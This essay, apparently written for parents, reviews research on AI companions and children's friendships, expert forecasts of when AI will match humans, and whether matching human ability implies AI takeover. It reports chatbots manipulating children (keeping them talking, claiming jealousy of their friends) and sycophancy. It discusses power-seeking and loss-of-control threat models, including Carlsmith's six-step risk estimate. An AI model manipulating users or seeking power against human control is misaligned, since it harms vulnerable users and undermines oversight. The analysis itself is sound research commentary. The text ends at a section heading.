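In the European survey, 72% of teenagers said conversations with AI were less meaningful than talking to people, or not meaningful at all. Only 3% found them more meaningful. When facing a challenge at school or in life, 46% would first try to solve it themselves, 40% would go to friends, family or teachers, and 9% would go to AI.

A separate survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland found the same order of preference, though AI was closer behind. According to The Express Tribune's *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*, 68% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with friends, 61% with parents, 51% with a chatbot and only 37% with psychologists. For some of them, AI may be competing more with professional help than with friends.

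About 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, which limits how many could be relying on AI alone. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have one.

These findings are good evidence against wholesale replacement, at least among teenagers and young adults, but weaker evidence against gradual replacement. People spend plenty of time on things they don't find meaningful, and a teenager could rate her friends far above a chatbot and still see them less than she did last year. Averages also hide small groups. If 9% of teenagers go to AI first, two or three in a class of 30 do, and they may be the ones with the fewest people to ask.

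### Why the link with loneliness doesn't settle the matter

Gallup found that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. Suppose a boy changes schools, has nobody to sit with at lunch and starts talking to a chatbot. A later survey would record a lonely boy with an AI companion. It would record the same thing if he had started with the chatbot and then drifted away from his friends. Depression could also cause both the loneliness and the chatting. Gallup's researchers say their findings can't distinguish between these explanations.

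National trends are no better as evidence. YouGov's *Latest study on chatbot use in Australia* shows loneliness falling from 39% to 29% between September 2025 and May 2026, while Australians were using chatbots in more personal ways. This timing doesn't show that chatbots made people less lonely.

Children who are already unhappy may be more drawn to warm chatbots. Kim and colleagues showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two short conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there to listen, while in the other it was supportive but pointed out that AI has no feelings. More of the adolescents preferred the first, and those who did had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who didn't. Reading the conversations could not have caused these difficulties,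 but more than half of them had used a companion app before, so earlier use could have contributed.

Following the same people over time helps a little in showing whether chatbots cause loneliness. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries and says that chatting with AI will make readers lonelier. That claim is too strong for the study to support, because the researchers didn't assign participants to use or avoid a chatbot.

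Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Both links were weak. Together they imply that someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of reduced contact, which is too little to notice.

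The direction of cause is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured contact and well-being at the same time. Feeling low might have led people to stay at home and talk to a chatbot. More worryingly, those who mainly wanted companionship at the start tended to be chatting more intensively a year later.

### What happens when people start or stop

Random assignment can show whether AI causes a difference, because chance alone decides who uses it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either chatted with the companion app Replika or played word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the results for the 183 participants. Overall, the chatbot made no difference to loneliness or to relationships with other people. Those who saw it as more human reported larger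 effects on their interactions with people, but this perception was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused those effects. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

This is reassuring about trying a companion for three weeks, but it is weaker evidence about people who seek one out and keep it for years. Trials that introduce people to AI, including one that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with adults in 2025, have the same limit because they can measure effects only on new users.

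In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block the main services. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for a day, by about 0.10 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and general well-being didn't improve.

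Surprisingly, about 84% of these people had used AI most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had been removing small occasions for contact by answering questions people would otherwise have asked each other.

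These results call for caution because participants knew which group they were in, and people who agree to give up AI for $40 a week may not be typical. About a quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. Of those who gave up AI for two weeks, 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

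If the explanation is right and applies to children, parents may be wrong to focus on companion apps rather than general chatbots like ChatGPT. A girl who asks ChatGPT how volcanoes work doesn't ask her grandfather, who would have told her about the time he climbed one. Banning companion apps wouldn't change that. But unlike many adults, a child still lives with people who talk to her whether or not she has a question.

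### How a companion could crowd out friends

The simplest way AI companions could weaken children's friendships is by taking time from them. An hour with a chatbot might otherwise have gone to a friend or to TikTok. Six in ten of Gallup's respondents said they often or always scroll through online content when they are lonely. A companion that replaces scrolling takes no time from friends, so to judge its effect, a parent would need to know what the child would otherwise have been doing.

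Children may also get less practice at disagreement. When two eight-year-olds quarrel over the rules of a game, each has to give way a little or lose a playmate. A chatbot will usually accept whatever rules the child proposes, and she can close the app if it doesn't. Chatbots' sycophancy probably makes this worse. According to Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), whom Zhao and colleagues cite, sycophantic AI makes dealing with people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. A child may come to find ordinary friends hard work before she has learned how to get on with them.

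Children also learn friendship by looking after someone else. One adult in Elon University's survey wrote that AI "doesn't get self-worth from how I feel about it" and that giving to others matters in real relationships. If a child tries to cheer up a chatbot, it makes no difference to the chatbot.

Kim and colleagues give reasons to expect these effects to be stronger in early adolescence. Children this age are still learning to work out what others think, are highly sensitive to what their peers think of them, and know relatively little about how AI works. Some children under 15 describe chatbots as friends much like their human ones. A companion offers easy acceptance at an age when it can be hardest to get from classmates.

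Some products may also discourage children from ending a conversation. Among Australian children who had used AI, 8% said it had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, 5% said it had suggested that only it really understood them, and 3% said it had claimed to be jealous of time they spent with friends or family. These are children's own reports, and a routine follow-up question could feel like pressure to keep talking, though a claim of jealousy is harder to misread.

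### How a companion could help

AI could also help a child prepare for talking to people. About 7% of the Australian users wanted to practise chatting or being in certain situations, and a similar share found it hard to talk to real people. A shy boy could practise asking to join a football game at break, though this works only if he then asks the other children.

In both conversations that Kim and colleagues wrote for their experiment, the chatbot encouraged the student to speak to the group, and the student decided to try. So a supportive chatbot can encourage a child to go back to other children. The warmer version also promised to have the student's back "no matter what happens", which would be comforting on a bad day but could make talking to the group feel less necessary.

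The adolescents rated the warmer chatbot 3.62 out of 5 for emotional closeness and the plainer one 2.83. The gap in helpfulness was about half as large, and Kim and colleagues consider the two similarly helpful. If that holds in real use, developers could remove much of the pretended affection without making chatbots much less helpful. Parents were more likely than their children to prefer the plainer version, so children might not choose it for themselves.

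The case for AI companions is strongest for children who have nobody else to talk to. A gay teenager in a small town may not know anyone he can safely tell, so a chatbot he confides in isn't replacing a friend. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness or helped users feel heard. But in Gallup's data, having no trusted adult outside the family stood out among the characteristics of young people without friendships of any kind. This is only another correlation, but it suggests another remedy, since a coach or an aunt can introduce a lonely child to other people, which a chatbot can't do.

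### Ages and uses without good evidence

None of these surveys includes children under 10. The Australian one starts at 10, the European one at 12 and Gallup's at 15. The results can't show how many six-year-olds talk to an AI toy, or what they believe about it. Young children may not respond as teenagers do, because a teenager who calls AI conversations less meaningful has years of human friendship to compare them with.

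None of the studies described here randomly assigned children to use a companion or go without one and then followed their friendships. Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with adolescents, but it measured their reactions to something they had read. A childhood friendship can take a year to form and another year to fade, but the Replika trial with adults lasted three weeks, and the trial in which adults gave up ChatGPT lasted two.

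The evidence is also poor about the children whom companions seem most likely to affect, for better or worse. Heavy users and isolated children each make up a small part of any general survey. Only 77 of the Australian children had used a companion app for personal purposes, too few for Herbert and colleagues to draw firm conclusions about how they used it. Researchers could learn more by recruiting children who already use companions, pausing the apps for a random half of them, and asking the children, their classmates and their teachers who spends time with whom.

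## When forecasters expect AI to match humans

Published forecasts of when AI will match people at some or all kinds of work range from 2027 to 2116. A child who started school this autumn will be about six in 2027 and 95 in 2116. Much of the range exists because forecasters are predicting different events, but researchers' answers still vary widely when they are asked the same question.

### How a survey produces a date

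The best-known dates come from a survey that Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023 and published in a journal two years later. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part. That is normal for a large survey of experts, and most groups responded at similar rates, but people who think a lot about AI's future may still have been more willing to answer. The answers are also three years old, which is a long time in this field.

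High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers. The 1,714 people who answered the question on HLMI each gave three pairs of years and probabilities. For example, one person might have given HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

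An average like this can hide deep disagreement. Suppose half of a group felt sure that HLMI would arrive by 2030, and the other half felt sure it would not arrive before 2100. The average probability would be 50% for every year in between, although nobody in the group would have given that answer. Real answers were less extreme but still varied widely.

| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
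|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between the first and second surveys and by 13 years between the second and third, which were little more than a year apart. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. The forecast date for full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans, was 28 years later in the second survey than in the first, then 48 years earlier in the third than in the second. In 2023, respondents also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037.

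### The 69-year gap

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to master every task, so it can't arrive before the automation of any single task, or of any job made up of tasks. Once machines can do everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, they can do the surgeon's job. So by the time HLMI exists, full automation of labor (FAOL) should exist too, or be very close. Respondents nevertheless put FAOL 69 years later than HLMI. The gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys, so it isn't peculiar to one sample.

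The 2023 answers contain a smaller contradiction of the same kind. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would solve long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. Respondents expected this to take 27 years, until 2050. As a group, they expected machines to do every task three years before they could do this one. The two dates can't both be right, though the contradiction may have arisen because different people answered the two questions.

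Nobody knows what causes the larger gap. Some respondents may have read FAOL as a question about adoption, as the researchers suspected. Others may have pictured physical work when thinking of occupations but not tasks. The questions also had different introductions. Only the one for HLMI included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs first may well have made them more cautious about predicting full automation.

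Whatever the cause, the gap shows that many of these researchers had only a rough sense that the event was some decades off, and the wording of the question helped determine the number they gave. The 2047 estimate is no more precise than "around the middle of the century, perhaps much sooner."

### What a change of wording does

Grace and colleagues tested one effect of wording. They gave a randomly chosen half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years, as in "when will the chance reach 50%?" They gave the other half fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. Because the assignment was random, differences between people can't explain the result. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, or by 2040, and the second group's in 34 years, or by 2057. A child who is five today would be 19 on the first date and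 36 on the second. The published date combines the two groups' answers, and nobody knows which version of the question produces better forecasts.

The statistical analysis adds some uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. This probably matters most for FAOL. If a respondent gives probabilities for dates up to 50 years ahead, and the headline date is 93 years ahead, that date depends on extrapolating the fitted curve.

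The survey still has some value, because an average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate if the errors point in different directions. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, argues in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. But AI researchers are experts in building AI, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge having no evidence that these researchers are unusually good at forecasting.

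Older polls are a further reason for caution. Müller and Bostrom report that 123 people at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary said when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty answered "never" and another fifty said it would take more than 50 years. In their own survey six years later, which defined HLMI more loosely as matching humans in most professions, the median expert gave it an even chance of arriving by 2040. They also remark that predictions about AI tend to be about 25 years ahead whenever they are made. Their own result fits this pattern fairly well, as does the 2023 survey's 24 years, but the 2016 survey's 45 years does not.

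Researchers' expectations have probably moved again. AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and titled the results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid stale answers by asking the same people new questions each month. Its panel, LEAP, has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025). It also includes 60 superforecasters, whom the institute describes in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* as people with a record of highly accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments.

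In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional better than nine in ten colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much as a person. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, a middle date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a middle date of 2047.

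These dates assume that AGI does happen, so someone with the median expert's answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of the 80% chance that it ever happens. The same person would put it at 60% by 2065, so their overall chance would pass 50% between those years.

The panel's date is oddly no earlier than the HLMI date from 2023, even though the panel's AGI doesn't have to do physical work, may fail at a tenth of each job and may be more expensive than a worker. The panellists had also seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. However, their AGI must beat excellent professionals, which is a higher standard, and the panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may give more weight to obstacles outside the laboratory.

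The form of the question may also have pushed the date back. Panellists predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 might answer 2045 because they think their colleagues will argue about it until then. According to a later note to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its account of an earlier question about rapid AI progress after a critic who writes as titotal explained an error in it. The error arose from the difference between predicting an event and predicting how a panel will judge it.

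### The shorter dates

Prediction platforms give earlier dates. On Metaculus, a website where people post and revise forecasts, each question has criteria for deciding whether the event has happened. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for the site's "weak" and "strong" versions of AGI fell from 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025, even when the criteria include robotics. They also describe models that project the growth of computing power and investment, which mostly point to the 2030s. They find the shift towards earlier dates more believable because several independent methods show it. But the methods may be less independent than they seem, since Metaculus forecasters can read the surveys and the models.

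The shortest forecasts tend to come from people who build AI or study its builders closely. Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, or about 2028 or 2029. Earlier in 2026 he expected it in three to five years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

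Shane Legg, who co-founded the same laboratory, distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories or symphonies. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and put full AGI three to six years later. In late November 2026 he raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%, Digg reported that month.

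Hassabis's definition of AGI is close to Legg's definition of full AGI, so their forecasts differ more than they seem to. The gap between stages of AGI that Legg gave in the interview would put full AGI in the early 2030s, a few years later than Hassabis expects it, though Legg may have shortened that gap since.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, now expects a narrower milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", even sooner. It defines this as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that this will probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. In August, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

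Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up. But METR wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, so Lifland and colleagues are concluding a lot from one uncertain number about one company. They also say that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think mistakes are unlikely to change the main result.

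| Forecast | Made in | What AI has to do | Physical work? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Yes | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, FAOL | 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | Yes | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Beat excellent professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks | No | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
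| Metaculus, from Sarma and colleagues | 2025 | Pass a set of stated tests | In some versions | About 2030 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognition | No | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg, minimal AGI | November 2026 | Cognitive tasks most people do | No | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Replace every human researcher at an AI company | No | Probably 2027 |

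A parent may read "AGI by 2029" and "2047" in the same week, and both forecasts could be right. A system could have every human cognitive ability in 2029 and still be unable to wire a house, or do it at a sensible price, until the 2040s. But different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because Hassabis and the panel are both talking about work that needs no body and are still about two decades apart. Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions from the same data.

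### The Millennium Prize check

Most of these forecasts can't be checked for years, but one already can. In August and September 2025, according to LEAP (2025), 277 of the panel's experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median estimate for this happening by 2040 was 60%. A quarter of the experts put it at 30% or less, and another quarter at 81% or more.

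About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A mathematician disputes how much credit OpenAI deserves, but the dispute hardly affects the forecast, because substantial help from AI would also have counted.

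Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so the fact that this one happened does not prove the cautious quarter of forecasters wrong, but they did score badly. A common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49, the median of 60% scores 0.16, and 81% scores about 0.04. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

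The timing was more surprising than the event. A forecaster who spread a 30% chance evenly over the years to 2040 would have given the first year about 2%. Even people who were bullish about AI didn't expect it so soon. The writer Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. Todd (2026) also notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected this kind of achievement in about 2054.

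In the 2023 survey, researchers expected the mathematics problem to be the last of 39 tasks that machines would manage, ten years after installing the electrical wiring in a new house. AI has now solved the problem, but new houses still need an electrician. Researchers were wrong about the order as well as the speed, which makes their forecasts a less reliable guide to which human skills will last longest.

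The early success doesn't do much to bring HLMI closer, because that date depends on the slowest task.

### Too slow on ability, about right on the economy

Todd checked several other forecasts over 18 months and found that most people had expected too little progress. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, he predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd says superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better.

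Most forecasters, including Todd, were right not to expect AI to have large effects on economic output or employment by now. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most had expected 4%. This error was much smaller than the one on mathematics.

Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that people should have expected anything promised in six months to take six to 18. The record looks worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four were wrong, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and another that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The fifth, that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true in 2025.

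The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The website picks the loudest claims and counts anything late as a miss, while Todd mostly looks at measurements that AI companies were already working to improve. Five predictions is also a very small sample, and Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, was partly judging his own work. Still, the successes in both lists are heavily mathematical, and the failures include a prediction about a whole profession.

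### What AI can do at the end of 2026

The broadest measure of current AI ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from 169. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain is roughly four months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more or less tied the record a week later.

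The index is good for comparing models, but it can't show how far AI is from matching people, because no score on it marks that point and a model's score depends on which tests are included.

METR's time horizons come closer to comparing AI with people. METR gives AI systems software tasks, records how long each task takes a human expert, and works out the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time. When the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The same experts gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, and superforecasters gave the same chance for 2028, though both dates may already look late.

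It isn't clear what such a horizon implies for whole jobs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what length of task would amount to automating a programmer, or whether any length would. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The measured tasks are also all software tasks, so a three-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI could look after a child for three hours, and an 80% success rate would be too low for childcare.

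Machines are furthest behind humans at physical work, which most recent forecasts leave out. In 2023, researchers expected machines to be able to fold laundry within ten years. Figure's humanoids can already fold towels, but they still fail at almost half of their household tasks in unfamiliar homes.

AI also does surprisingly badly at one purely intellectual task, judging research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang ran the test on newer models in November. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, although that model tied for the top of Epoch's index the same month.

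With only 92 pairs, guessing would often score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. The newer models may not be worse than the older one, but they weren't clearly better, as they should have been if judgement had improved along with everything else. Experts also disagree about which research is promising, so the "right" answers are a matter of opinion.

### Tasks with answers that a computer can check

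In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) attribute this pattern to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a reliable way to check the result. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, or run a program to see whether it works. Developers can therefore let a model attempt such tasks millions of times and reward it whenever it succeeds. They can't train a model this way to choose promising research topics, because it may take years to find out whether a choice was good.

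Much of what parents do is open-ended in the same way. A father who lets his anxious daughter stay home from school may not know for months whether he was right, and he will never find out what would have happened if he had sent her. A developer could train a model on people's ratings of its advice instead of on outcomes, but that risks making the model sycophantic.

AI may not always lag further behind people in open-ended work than in mathematics and code. Developers have strong reasons to find ways of scoring such work, and chatbots became good at ordinary conversation even though no computer can check a conversation as it checks a proof. AI's high scores on written tests of emotional understanding also show that some social skills can be tested with questions that have clear answers. It seems safest to treat progress on mathematics and code as poor evidence of how soon AI will match people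 at judgement or care, but not as evidence that it never will.

The other half of the essay is about what happens once AI can do something. Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that superintelligence would follow. But they argue that AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital has to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before a better diagnostic system changes much, and a more capable model doesn't shorten many of those steps.

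The forecasts that can be checked so far fit this view quite well, though it is early. AI ran years ahead of predictions in mathematics, while its effect on employment stayed small, as most forecasters had expected. Lifland and colleagues would reply that AI companies are organisations too, that they adopt AI faster than anyone else, and that slow adoption in hospitals won't hold back a laboratory that automates its own research. If they are right, AI's abilities could leap ahead while schools are still deciding on homework policies. The two groups disagree most about how fast AI research can speed itself up, and the next year or two should provide good evidence.

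### How much the forecasts cover care

In principle HLMI includes social and emotional work, though some respondents may have excluded comforting a child along with jury service. None of the 39 specific tasks that Grace and colleagues asked about involved caring for anyone, and the closest was probably handling phone calls to a bank. Two of the four occupations, surgeon and shop assistant, involve dealing with people, but neither seems a good test of tenderness.

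The researchers surveyed most often named computing and mathematical jobs as likely to be among the last that machines could take over, with 91 answers. Science was next with 77, followed by healthcare practitioners with 56, then management and the arts. Teaching and childcare were not in the top five. The researchers may have thought that machines would master those jobs sooner, excluded them because parents want a person to do them, or not thought of them. The high number of computing answers suggests that many people named work close to their own.

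The panel's definition of AGI covers paid work that is mostly non-physical, such as counselling, but not unpaid parenting. It also allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job. An AI could write up a school counsellor's notes, schedule her meetings and give sound advice on exam nerves, yet miss that a boy is frightened to go home. It would still count as AGI if noticing such fear were among the tasks it is allowed to fail.

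Working out what other people feel is a cognitive ability, so Hassabis's and Legg's definitions should include it, but the tests they mention measure other abilities. For example, a system could derive general relativity from the physics of 1911 and still be unable to tell that a child was upset.

The forecasts most relevant to social life cover how many people will use AI and how it will affect them, but not when AI will be good at socializing. Tetlock and Karger report that the median expert expects AI to provide daily companionship to 15% of American adults by 2030, about two and a half times the share at the time of the survey. That could happen even if AI companions don't improve, because people already use them. In the spring 2026 survey, 68% of the experts and 67% of the public thought that AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared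 with 51% of superforecasters. Most of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the country to be positive.

A forecast about care would need a more specific question with a checkable result. For example, the panel could predict by what year lonely teenagers who talk to an AI for twelve months will end up with as many close friends as those who see a good youth worker. These predictions might be no better than the ones on mathematics, but they would be about something parents want to know.

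## Why matching human ability is not the same as taking control

Even if the boldest forecasters are right and machines match people at all cognitive work before 2030, that wouldn't settle who is in charge. The best mathematician in a school is seldom its head teacher, and her ability wouldn't get her the job if the governors refused to appoint her.

### What a takeover needs besides ability

Active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human control, takes more than ability. A system also needs goals that conflict with what people want. A goal here is whatever a system's behaviour reliably works towards, so a machine can have one without feeling anything. The system also needs access to resources such as money, computers or people who will act for it, and the safeguards have to fail.

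Bengio and colleagues similarly think loss of control requires both sufficient capabilities and a "harmful propensity", meaning a tendency to use those capabilities in ways that undermine human control. A locksmith could open every door on her street, but her neighbours don't worry because she has no wish to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes assessments of how often and why AI systems use capabilities that could undermine human control. It adds that people could cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly independent systems, which would not need to escape.

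Ability is also less likely to bring control when the opposition is strong. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers the popular argument that humans should be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves, because humans decide the fate of chimpanzees by being more intelligent. He finds this suggestive but far from conclusive, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never decided the fate of mice. He also points out that a system could outperform the best individual workers and still lose to the best organisations, which would have advanced technology and AI systems of their own. However, copies of one AI system might coordinate far better than any group of people.

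### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Such a system might still be unable to tie a shoelace. A machine that only matched a competent person at every task would not meet his standard.

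He split the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
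| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the third step 40%. A fully safe system may be very hard to build, because developers reward systems for good behaviour without directly choosing or understanding the goals behind it. But training hard against visible misbehaviour may help a lot, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before release. He also gives the fifth step 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from disempowering everyone.

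If the first step is certain and the other numbers stay the same, Carlsmith's overall estimate rises only from about 5% to 7.9%. The second step may be close to certain as well, because companies already compete to sell AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. If both steps are certain, the estimate is 9.9%. It stays low mostly because of the later steps, where developers might get the goals right or people might contain the failures.

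The later numbers may change, however. If such systems arrive in 2029 instead of 2060, developers will have three fewer decades to learn how to make them safe, so 40% for the third step may be too low.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Becoming certain of the first step would not have raised it above 10%, even with the extra percentage point or two he had suggested for scenarios outside the six steps. He must have become more worried about a later step or trusted the calculation less.

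### The trouble with multiplying

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one danger of such calculations the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so an argument tends to look weaker the more steps it has. Dividing an argument into six steps at 80% each gives a total of 26%, while dividing the same argument into three gives 51%.

It is also hard to imagine having learned that the earlier steps were true. By Carlsmith's fifth step, companies have released unsafe systems and the world has suffered enormous damage without fixing the problem. Someone living through that might be much gloomier about what comes next than someone imagining it in 2021. Disaster could also happen without every step being true, for instance if a laboratory built such a system out of curiosity when there was little money in it. Carlsmith therefore treats his total as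 a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

He replies that using fewer steps can also mislead, because it hides how many things have to go wrong. He reworked the argument in three steps, then as a list of reasons things might go well, and got about 5% each time. These matching results are a weak check because he tried to keep the new numbers consistent with the old ones.

When he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also admits that he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues, who are far more worried about it than most people. The calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding how worried to be.

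### The argument that takeover is the default

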